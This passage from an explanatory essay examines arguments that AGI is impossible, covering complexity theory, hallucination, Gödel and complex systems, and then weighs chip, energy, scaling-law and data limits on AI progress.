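Here s is a situation, Bₛ is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 over a fixed power of the situation's length, n. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thought is a kind of computation, so a suitable program exists. They ask only whether Dr. Ingenia can find it in polynomial time.

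The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives example inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this puzzle is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

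Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method. The solver can run it on the labelled examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beats chance, a perfect program must exist, and if repeated attempts all fail, it almost certainly doesn't. So a fast method for learning human behaviour would also solve an NP-hard problem quickly.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the flaw in that last step. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof runs it on the puzzle's examples, which could come from almost any source. A method can succeed on human data and fail on the puzzle's examples, because human data have a great deal of structure. For example, people's chess moves nearly always follow the rules of chess.

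The same reasoning would also rule out things that programs can already do. The mathematics stays the same if "labels for photographs" replaces "human behaviour", yet neural networks learned to label the photographs in the ImageNet collection in 2012. The reasoning would even imply that no program can learn to separate dark images from bright ones. The theorem establishes only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program can generate, which computer scientists already knew.

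A defender might reply that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour must include some unlearnable patterns. One candidate is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that examples give no useful clue to the rule. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become easy if the training data include the person's intermediate steps or the algorithm's code. An AI could also run the code for a hash function, as a person would, without learning the function from examples.

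Learning methods have built-in preferences for some patterns over others; convolutional networks, for instance, suit natural images. Sceptics sometimes cite the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no learning method is better than the rest when averaged over all possible problems. Grigoryan (2026), in *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, warns against reading this as proof that no better method exists for a particular problem. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that it is learnable.

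### Does the fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis matter?

Even without that flaw, the proof would need the unproved assumption that no fast algorithm can solve NP-hard problems, even if it uses random numbers and is allowed occasional mistakes. This assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, is slightly stronger than the conjecture that P ≠ NP.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published AI-generated refutations of a different conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. By the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out a smaller factor,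 it is

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. The exponent grows more slowly than n, which refutes the hypothesis, but the total is still far more than polynomial. The result therefore leaves NP ⊄ BPP and the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues untouched. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow lists P versus NP among the problems that AI has not solved.

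It does weaken one reading of their result. They write that scaling up to human-level situations would take an "astronomical" amount of resources. NP-hardness, together with NP ⊄ BPP, rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, and researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that a problem takes exponential time. Anyone who claims that learning takes exponential time now needs another argument.

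The new algorithm makes no practical difference. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. Fortnow predicts that it will never beat the methods people already use. Those existing methods are a bigger problem for the sceptics, because they solve many large, useful cases of 3-SAT even though the problem is NP-hard, which is a statement about the worst case. Fortnow can hardly think of a practical problem, apart from breaking codes, that still requires a proof that P = NP. Learning human behaviour could likewise be feasible even if learning in general is not.

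The refutation also shows that experts can be wrong about which problems are hard. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a two-year-old draft on why people believed several conjectures about hardness. People believed P ≠ NP partly because many had tried and failed to find a fast algorithm for NP-hard problems. The draft gave the same reason for believing that two other standard problems, 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths, had no substantially faster algorithm. AI helped refute these last two beliefs in October. P ≠ NP has better support, because a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would also give one for every other problem in NP, but nobody has proved it.

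### Are hallucinations unavoidable?

A hallucination is a confident false answer. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that every LLM must produce some. They use the diagonal argument with which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. One lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the truth so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second, and so on:

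| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| "Truth" | No | Yes | No |

Every model on the list is wrong at least once, and a small change to the construction makes each one wrong infinitely often. No new architecture or training data can prevent this, because the list includes every model that a computer could run.

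The theorem is correct, but the "truth" in it is an artificial function constructed only to differ from the models' answers. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) calls such a function a "nemesis". It is unrelated to facts such as the capital of France or the side effects of a drug, so the proof leaves open whether a model could be right about everything people ask.

"Infinitely many" errors can also be very rare. Suppose a model is wrong about exactly one string of each length. It makes infinitely many mistakes, but there are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 binary digits, so one picked at random would almost never be the mistake. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the theorem and still concludes that the probability of hallucination can be made negligible.

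A model can avoid false answers by declining to answer. If "I don't know" is always acceptable, the diagonal construction fails, because no choice of correct answer makes that reply wrong. A model that always says "I don't know" is useless, so the practical difficulty is knowing when to say it.

Developers have given models poor incentives to learn this. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that the vast majority of popular tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that is only 10% sure then expects 0.1 points from a guess and none from abstaining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer instead cost three points, a model with confidence p would expect

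p − 3(1 − p)

points from answering, which is positive only when p is above 75%. Less confident models would do better to abstain. Much hallucination may therefore come from how people grade models, and developers can change that. AGI doesn't require perfection in any case, and LEAP's definition allows a system to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job.

### Does Gödel's theorem separate minds from machines?

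The oldest of these arguments predates LLMs by decades and rests on a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. If a set of formal rules F is consistent, covers basic arithmetic, and could be listed by a computer, then there is a true statement that F cannot prove. One such statement, G, amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it would have proved something false.

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used this to argue that the mind is not a computer, and the physicist Roger Penrose later did the same. Suppose a mathematician's reasoning were equivalent to some F. The mathematician can see that G is true, but F can't prove it, so the two are not equivalent. The same would apply to any other F, so no computer could match a human mathematician.

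The argument fails where the mathematician "sees" that G is true. Gödel's theorem establishes only that

if F is consistent, then G is true

and F can prove this conditional statement too. To go further, the mathematician must know that F is consistent. That might be easy for a short list of axioms, but F is supposed to contain everything the mathematician is capable of concluding, including any mistakes. Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman both objected to the assumption that people are infallible, according to *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019).

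LLMs don't fit the argument either. An LLM makes mistakes and contradicts itself, so its output isn't a consistent formal system. It can also accept new axioms, as mathematicians sometimes do. Some statements can't be proved in Lean, but mathematicians who use the same axioms face the same limit, and it didn't prevent Claude from proving the Riemann hypothesis.

### Is intelligence too complex to model?

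In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems, which nobody can model adequately. Since a computer can only run models, they conclude that no computer can do what people do.

Their formal argument relies on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example from Ole Peters, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5% a round, but a win and a loss together leave a player with 10% less money. After 100 rounds, a $100 stake has become about $13,150 on average, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 cents.

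Machine learning has a similar problem when the future differs from the past. The usual guarantees that a model will work on new data assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, so good results in training don't guarantee good performance later.

One reply is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a bounded range of inputs. They answer, correctly, that this shows only that suitable parameters exist, and add that human behaviour may not be a fixed function. Another reply is that the brain is a physical system, and a powerful enough computer could simulate any physical system. They object that nobody could measure the state of the brain's roughly 10²⁶ particles. But they concede that they "do not claim that a complex system's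 dynamics are uncomputable once known", so their argument is about what people can find out rather than what computers can calculate.

AGI may be possible even if nobody ever models a brain, because an AI has to match what people achieve, not the physical processes in their brains. Chess programs beat every grandmaster without simulating a human brain. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that a model will fail. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will be unable to cope with token sequences absent from their training data. Astra's success at unfamiliar games and Claude's Riemann proof count against this. A defender could answer that games and proofs have fixed rules, unlike a conversation or a career. That is a reasonable doubt about how far these successes extend, but it is an empirical claim, not a theorem.

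### Would the same proof forbid human intelligence?

People are generally intelligent, so a valid proof that AI can't be must depend on some difference between AI and people. LeCun's formula doesn't, because it applies equally to people. A bookkeeper who gets 1% of entries wrong and never corrects them has the same 0.004% chance of making 1,000 entries without an error, which is why bookkeepers check their totals.

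The TC⁰ limit has a rough counterpart in the brain. At Bostrom's figure of about 100 signals a second, neurons can complete only about 50 sequential steps in half a second. People can't multiply two eight-digit numbers at a glance either, and like transformers, they get around this by writing down intermediate results.

The diagonal argument applies to anything whose answers a computer could in principle reproduce, which includes people if thought is computation. *The Infinite Choice Barrier* claims to prove AGI impossible because any algorithm must give a poor answer to at least one problem in an infinite set, but this argument has a similar weakness, since no person has the best answer to every problem. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley even wrote a Gödel sentence for a human being in his reply to Lucas: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can assert it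 without contradiction.

Penrose thinks the brain uses physical processes that no computer can reproduce. If so, machines might be unable to match it, but Gödel's theorem doesn't show that such processes exist, and no experiment has found one. Landgrebe and Smith claim that the brain responds well to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". But evolution and years of childhood prepare the brain, and like a computer, it can learn only from the past. As strict materialists, Landgrebe and Smith also accept that a physical system can cope with a changing world, so they would have to explain what the brain does that a computer cannot.

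The case of van Rooij and colleagues is less straightforward. They allow that thinking may be easy to compute. This fits the view that the mind must work within realistic limits of time and resources, which *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes as general among cognitive scientists. In their theorem, the hard part is finding the right program. Children seem to find one from far less data than Dr. Ingenia has, but a defender of the theorem can say that children inherit most of the program, and that evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to produce what they inherit. Developers don't have to repeat that search from the beginning, because they can design a network's built-in preferences and train it on what people have already written, including the steps of their reasoning.

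## Will chips, energy or data set a limit before AGI?

Even if AGI is possible in principle, it could need more chips, electricity or text than anyone can supply. Today's largest data centres are probably big enough to run it, and companies can probably keep enlarging them quickly until about 2030. After that, growth is likely to slow because of the cost, unless AI has begun to transform the economy by then. Human-written text may run short at about the same time, but developers have found partial substitutes.

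### The von Neumann bottleneck

Nearly every modern computer keeps its memory separate from its processor. The processor has to fetch each number from memory before using it, and fetching often takes more time and energy than calculating. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who described this separated design in 1945.

In a January 2026 talk, *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, Stanford computer architect John Hennessy gave typical figures for the energy that chip operations use. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Reading from memory outside the processor takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, or roughly 1,200 to 2,400 times as much. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and needs about a quarter of the energy per read, but each read still takes several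 hundred times as much energy as the multiplication.

LLMs put a heavy load on memory because they need their parameters again for every token. Each parameter takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. According to NVIDIA, its Rubin chip can do 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers and read 19.2 × 10¹² bytes a second from its memory:

(17.5 × 10¹⁵) / (19.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 911 operations per byte

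An 8-bit parameter takes up one byte, so the chip could do 911 operations in the time it takes to read one parameter. A single user's token requires only two operations per parameter, so the arithmetic circuits are idle 99.8% of the time.

Companies get around this by serving many users at once, so the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for every user. The table shows the effect for a model with 100 billion parameters, which fits in one Rubin chip's memory.

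| Users served at once | Time to read the parameters | Time to calculate | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 ms | 0.01 ms | 192 |
| 100 | 5.2 ms | 1.1 ms | 19,200 |
| 456 | 5.2 ms | 5.2 ms | 87,500 |
| 2,000 | 5.2 ms | 22.9 ms | 87,500 |

Up to 456 users, each additional user adds almost nothing to the cost. Beyond that, the limit is how fast the chip can do arithmetic. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, does the same calculation in *Reiner Pope*, a lecture recorded for Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, and says that serving users one at a time can be a thousand times less economical. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, but the chip still has to read nearly all of them to serve a large group of users, so these models need larger groups. Pope estimates that such a model needs 2,000 to 3,000 users at a time, which a company with hundreds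 of millions of customers can easily reach.

Sharing doesn't help with the record the model stores of each user's earlier text, which is different for every user and grows as the text gets longer. By Pope's calculation, once the text passes the length at which memory and arithmetic are in balance, doubling it halves the share of the chip's arithmetic that the model can use. Some newer models reduce the problem by reading only part of the record at each step. The problem matters most for agents on long tasks, which build up long records and are also the systems that forecasters expect to become AGI.

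AI chips' arithmetic has sped up more than their memory. According to Hennessy's figures, operations per second rose 50-fold between the second and seventh generations of Google's AI chip, the TPU, while memory speed rose only 12-fold. The memory bottleneck therefore makes AI more expensive than the chips' advertised speed suggests, but it doesn't stop models from becoming more capable.

### Dettmers's case against AGI

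Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for methods for running models with low-precision numbers, makes the best-known hardware argument against AGI in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025). He thinks people who expect AGI treat computation as abstract, when it has to happen in a physical machine.

Dettmers argues that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but data still has to travel across the chip, so memory takes up more and more of the area. He claims that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on improvements they can make only once, such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), special circuits for multiplying matrices, and number formats that shrank from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. He expected improvements in connecting chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.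 He also considers the transformer close to physically optimal, so he doesn't expect a better network design to help much.

His other main claim is that "linear progress needs exponential resources". In particle physics, for example, each new experiment costs far more than the last and often settles less. In AI, he argues, better chips used to offset the rising costs, but chips have stopped improving and companies now have to pay the full cost. In December 2025 he estimated that scaling had one or perhaps two years left. He argues that a superintelligence would face the same rising costs when it tried to improve itself, so it could fill gaps in what AI can do but could not set off an intelligence explosion.

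Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Dettmers thinks that true AGI must also do physical work and that data from the physical world is too expensive to collect. This objection doesn't apply to AGI as LEAP defines it, which covers only non-physical jobs.

### Have chips stopped improving?

Chip performance per dollar has kept improving since 2018. *What you need to know about AI chips*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that it has doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s. The group's *Trends in AI* gives a faster rate of 49% a year since 2023, although nearly all of that gain came after mid-2024, when buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

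Dettmers's account of where the gains come from is better supported. Halving the number of bits per value roughly doubles a chip's speed, and Epoch AI agrees that manufacturers had used up most of the easy gains from doing so by 2025. Comparing chips at a fixed 16 bits removes this effect. The figures for the first three chips come from *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post on the future of computing power, and those for the last come from NVIDIA.

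| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Gain over the previous chip |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 0.3 × 10¹⁵ | – |
| H100 (2022) | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 3.3x |
| Blackwell (2024) | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5x |
| Rubin (2026) | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6x |

The gains are shrinking, as he predicted. But Rubin does nearly nine times as many operations per second with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so its designers evidently focused mostly on low precision. NVIDIA projects that Rubin will produce tokens at a tenth of Blackwell's cost. Even if the real saving is half that, GPUs have improved meaningfully since he wrote that they no longer could.

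He is also wrong that better chips used to cancel out the rising cost. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.49 a year, spending still has to grow by

5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4 times a year

which is close to Epoch AI's own estimate of 3.5. Costs were already growing exponentially while chips improved. At 3.4 times a year, spending on a training run takes 3.8 years to grow a hundredfold. If chips stopped improving altogether, it would take 2.9 years. An end to chip progress would therefore bring the financial limit forward by about a year, which is significant but less drastic than his essay suggests.

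### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, answered within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his case. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Fu also argues that 2025's models lagged behind the hardware because developers had trained them on older chips.

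Using chips perfectly would make training five times as fast, which is only about one year's growth at the present rate. The actual gain would be smaller because real systems never reach 100% utilization, and it would happen only once, like the gains from the chip features that Dettmers lists. Chip utilization is low when finished models run, partly because the von Neumann bottleneck leaves circuits idle until data arrives, and software can only partly correct that.

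Still, the evidence since then supports Fu on how much room is left. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. The 4.6-fold figure takes into account memory and communication between chips. In September, Epoch AI found that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, far more than chips alone could explain.

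Fu's point about delay has held up too. Astra, which OpenAI trained on Blackwell chips, was a clear advance on earlier models. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has kept rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This counts against Dettmers's suggestion that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau.

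A steady gain of 14 points a year while computation grows fivefold annually fits Dettmers's rule that linear progress requires exponentially more resources. But we can't tell from the rule how much more progress AGI requires. Companies can pay for this exponential growth for a few more years, which may be enough if AGI requires only a little more progress.

Dettmers's own later work also shows how far software can reduce the need for chips. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he describes how five researchers built a competitive coding agent with 32 GPUs, and later 96. They trained it on the output of a larger model, so the method makes existing abilities much cheaper but is less useful for creating new ones. In *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a January 2026 debate, he and Fu both stressed that agents are already valuable to people who know how to use them.

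### What does a tenfold increase buy?

For pretraining, researchers have an exact version of the rule about linear progress. They call it a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the average of −log p over all tokens, which measures how badly the model predicts text.
- E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
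- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- A and B set how much loss comes from having too small a network and too little data.
- α and β set how quickly these two losses shrink as N and D grow.

In a 2022 paper that introduced the model Chinchilla, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula to over 400 training runs. They got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Later researchers revised these values, but the shape of the curve is the same. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, which gives the following results:

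| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.13 | – |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.91 | 0.22 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.80 | 0.11 |
| 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 1.75 | 0.06 |

Making both the network and the dataset ten times larger takes a hundred times as much computation, and each step gives roughly half the improvement of the one before. Increasing only one works less well. A trillion-parameter network trained on 2 trillion tokens would still have a loss of 1.87, and the shortage of data would account for most of the loss that further scaling could remove.

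A small drop in loss can still matter a great deal. Most tokens are easy to predict, so the average hides the few that decide whether a proof or a program works. The formula also covers only pretraining, so it can't predict what reinforcement learning or test-time compute will add, and it doesn't specify a loss at which a model becomes AGI. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, forecasts that scaling will keep improving performance on tasks where AI is already making progress, but says this trend can't be used to predict when general intelligence will arrive.

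### How long can companies keep building?

Training computation grows fivefold a year, but Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. The leading companies have kept up this pace by taking a larger share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of working AI chips at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together used less than half.

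If those two companies quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total. For computing power to keep quadrupling every year, the industry would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year.

That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Three more doublings would take it to $8 trillion, or nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. If spending stopped growing, Epoch AI expects progress would continue, because each year's spending would still add chips, the chips would still improve, and researchers could still find better methods.

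*Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic. It forecasts that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Repeating the scale-up of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would then take another 20 to 25 years.

Construction times may also slow the growth of computing power. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and larger projects take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year of delay. A trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030 on present trends, but around 2035 with these delays. Training runs could still grow quickly for a while if companies gave them a larger share of their chips, leaving fewer for customers and experiments.

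Chip production depends on very few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips, three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Epoch AI considers HBM perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025, so memory limits the number of chips as well as their speed. A war or an accident in Taiwan could delay AGI more abruptly than any of the trends in this section.

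### Is there enough electricity?

An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of all AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. Chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, but companies install new ones faster than that, so total consumption keeps rising.

The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In November 2026, the site with the most computing power was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no larger site opens first, growth will have slowed noticeably but come nowhere near stopping, with the largest site's computing power taking at least 11 months to double, compared with seven months over the previous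 two years.

Epoch AI projects that AI data centres will use between 1% and a little over 2% of the world's electricity by 2030. That total is less of a problem than delivering several gigawatts to one place. Companies could instead spread a training run over several sites, and Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

*AI in 2030* concludes that present trends can continue until 2030, when the largest models would use 1,000 times as much computation as those of 2025. Each cluster used to train them would cost about $200 billion. An earlier Epoch AI study, reported by The Decoder, found that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4, would be technically feasible by 2030.

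| Input | Recent growth | When growth may slow |
|---|---|---|
| Money for a training run | 3.5x a year | Late 2020s, as total spending passes $1 trillion a year |
| New AI chips, by computing power | 2.5x a year | When spending does, or sooner if memory runs short |
| Power at the largest site | Doubles every 10 months | No firm limit before 2030 |
| Training text | 2.7x a year | Possibly before 2030 |

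If these estimates are roughly right, the chance of reaching AGI in a given year is unusually high until about 2030 and lower after that, because the computation available for AI will never again grow so quickly. If AGI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, people who expect it to come from scaling should therefore predict it many years later than they did before. Those who expect it to come from a new idea have less reason to change their forecast, though testing new ideas also requires chips.

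### Will developers run out of text?

Under the scaling law, a larger training run needs more data as well as more parameters. At Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would use around 800 trillion tokens. LeCun estimates that nearly all the public text on the internet amounts to 30 trillion tokens. Companies could therefore build a cluster large enough for such a run without having enough text to train on.

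According to Epoch AI, training datasets recently grew 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a developer who uses 15 trillion tokens today would need 30 trillion in about eight months and 300 trillion in three years. Even if the usable stock of text were ten times LeCun's estimate, it would not last beyond 2030. Training on the same text a few times works nearly as well as training on new text, but each further repetition helps less.

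If human-written text runs short, developers can also train on images, audio and video, which are far more plentiful. They can also have models write synthetic text, such as worked solutions or rewritten versions of existing documents. Synthetic text helps most when its mistakes can be filtered out, since a model that trains on its own unchecked output may only reinforce its existing errors.

Reinforcement learning needs much less human text, because the model's own successful attempts become training data. Developers can therefore use computation to produce data, which is why Epoch AI thinks that human-written text might run out by 2030 but that developers will still have data to train on. Companies have already moved toward this kind of training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than its predecessor.

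Sceptics doubt this can continue for long. In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that developers had already increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. They could do this because they had started from almost nothing, but another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. At a growth rate of five times a year, it would take more than eight years, even if the money and chips were available.

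*Slowdown After 2028* raises a different doubt, that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities the model already gained from pretraining. If so, a shortage of text would eventually limit reinforcement learning too. The mathematical results of 2026 make this less likely, because no earlier text contained the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude and the Lean community certified. Fields without an automatic checker still depend on human examples and judgement, so a shortage of text is more likely to hold AI back there.

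### The brain runs on 20 watts

The human brain uses about 20 watts, so 2 gigawatts would power 100 million brains. A physical system can therefore be generally intelligent on very little energy. Unless the brain relies on something no machine can copy, no law of physics prevents an artificial system from doing the same. But that doesn't mean today's chips can match the brain's efficiency, or that anyone knows how to write the software.

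Nobody knows how much computation the brain performs. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating it and found that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second might be enough to match what the brain does. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. Cotra's biological anchors started from estimates like these.

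NVIDIA specifies a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips, which comes to 2,500 watts per chip with cooling and everything else included. At 16-bit precision, matching Carlsmith's figures would take:

| Operations per second | Rubin chips | Power | Compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.0025 | 6 W | 0.3x |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.25 | 625 W | 31x |
| 10¹⁷ | 25 | 62.5 kW | 3,125x |
| 10²¹ | 250,000 | 625 MW | 31 million x |

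By the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power, a Rubin chip is more efficient than the brain, but by the 10¹⁷ estimate it is thousands of times less efficient. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s and can do about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations a second, so even 10²¹ is within its reach. A shortage of raw computing power is therefore unlikely to prevent AGI, though it could make AGI very expensive to run.

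Memory makes the comparison less favourable. Bostrom's figures of 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each give 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses. At one byte per synapse, storing them would take about 1,700 Rubin chips. Reading every synapse 100 times a second, his figure for how often they signal, would take about 2,600 chips and 6.5 megawatts. That is about a hundred times as many chips as the arithmetic needs at 10¹⁷ operations a second. The brain doesn't have to move values to a separate processor, because each synapse both stores a value and uses it. Copies of an AI can share the hardware, though, because a chip can read a parameter once and use it for hundreds of copies, which brains can't do.

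In a forum comment, Dettmers argues that silicon can never match the brain's density, because a chip packed that tightly would overheat. He may be right, but a data centre can spread its chips over a larger space. In his essay, he also argues that human brains can't grow any larger, because a pregnant woman could not supply enough energy for two larger brains. But a company that wants a larger model can buy more power, as long as the model earns enough to pay for it.

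### Would a different kind of chip help?

Engineers are working on several alternatives to conventional chips. Their published results are real but small compared with the systems that run frontier models.

**Neuromorphic chips** imitate neurons, keeping memory next to each processing unit and sending signals only when something changes. Intel's Hala Point, completed in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws at most 2,600 watts. In 2025, researchers ran a language model on Intel's Loihi 2, the chip used in Hala Point. The model produced tokens up to three times as fast as a comparable transformer on a small GPU and used half the energy, but it had only 370 million parameters, and Kimi K3 has more than 7,000 times as many.

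**In-memory computing** does the arithmetic inside the memory, often by letting electrical currents add up, which reduces the data movement behind the von Neumann bottleneck. In September 2025, Nathan Leroux and colleagues described a design for the attention step of a transformer that might use up to 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. They based this estimate on simulated circuits and a model about as good as GPT-2, from 2019. Analogue circuits are also noisy, so developers have to adapt a model to tolerate small errors.

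**Photonic chips** calculate with light. In April 2025, the company Lightmatter reported in *Nature* that its photonic processor had run standard image and language networks and played Atari games, almost as accurately as ordinary chips. It did 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts. Nvidia's Rubin does about 60 times as many at 16-bit precision, and about twice as many per watt even with cooling included. For now, light is more useful for carrying data between chips, as it already does in Google's TPU systems.

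**Quantum computers** are the least relevant to AGI for now. In October 2025, Google reported that its 105-qubit Willow chip had run a physics calculation 13,000 times faster than a leading supercomputer could. But nobody has shown that a quantum computer could train a large neural network faster than GPUs, and even loading trillions of parameters into one would be very hard.

Groq's digital chips are a less exotic change that has already reached the market. They keep data in fast memory on the processor itself, so the data travels a much shorter distance. NVIDIA now sells racks of them to work alongside Rubin, and projects that on models with a trillion parameters the combination will process up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as its previous system. That is NVIDIA's own estimate for favourable cases, but the design shows that engineers can reduce the bottleneck without abandoning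 digital hardware.

AGI probably doesn't need the more exotic designs. They would matter more for its price, and for how long progress can continue once companies can't keep multiplying their spending. Hennessy agrees with Dettmers that designers have taken most of the easy gains from specialized chips, and thinks scaling existing models alone is unlikely to produce AGI. He still suggests AGI might arrive in five to ten years, through new algorithms, models and chips designed together.

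## Do high test scores carry over to ordinary work?

AI's high test scores carry over only partly to ordinary work. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. But when Epoch AI gave it and five other models eleven routine tasks from its own office, a person would have had to correct or redo every result. AI is improving quickly at paid work, however. On one test made from freelance projects, the best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about nine months. For judging whether AI meets definitions of AGI based on paid work, results like these matter more than mathematics scores.

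### Developers timed with and without AI

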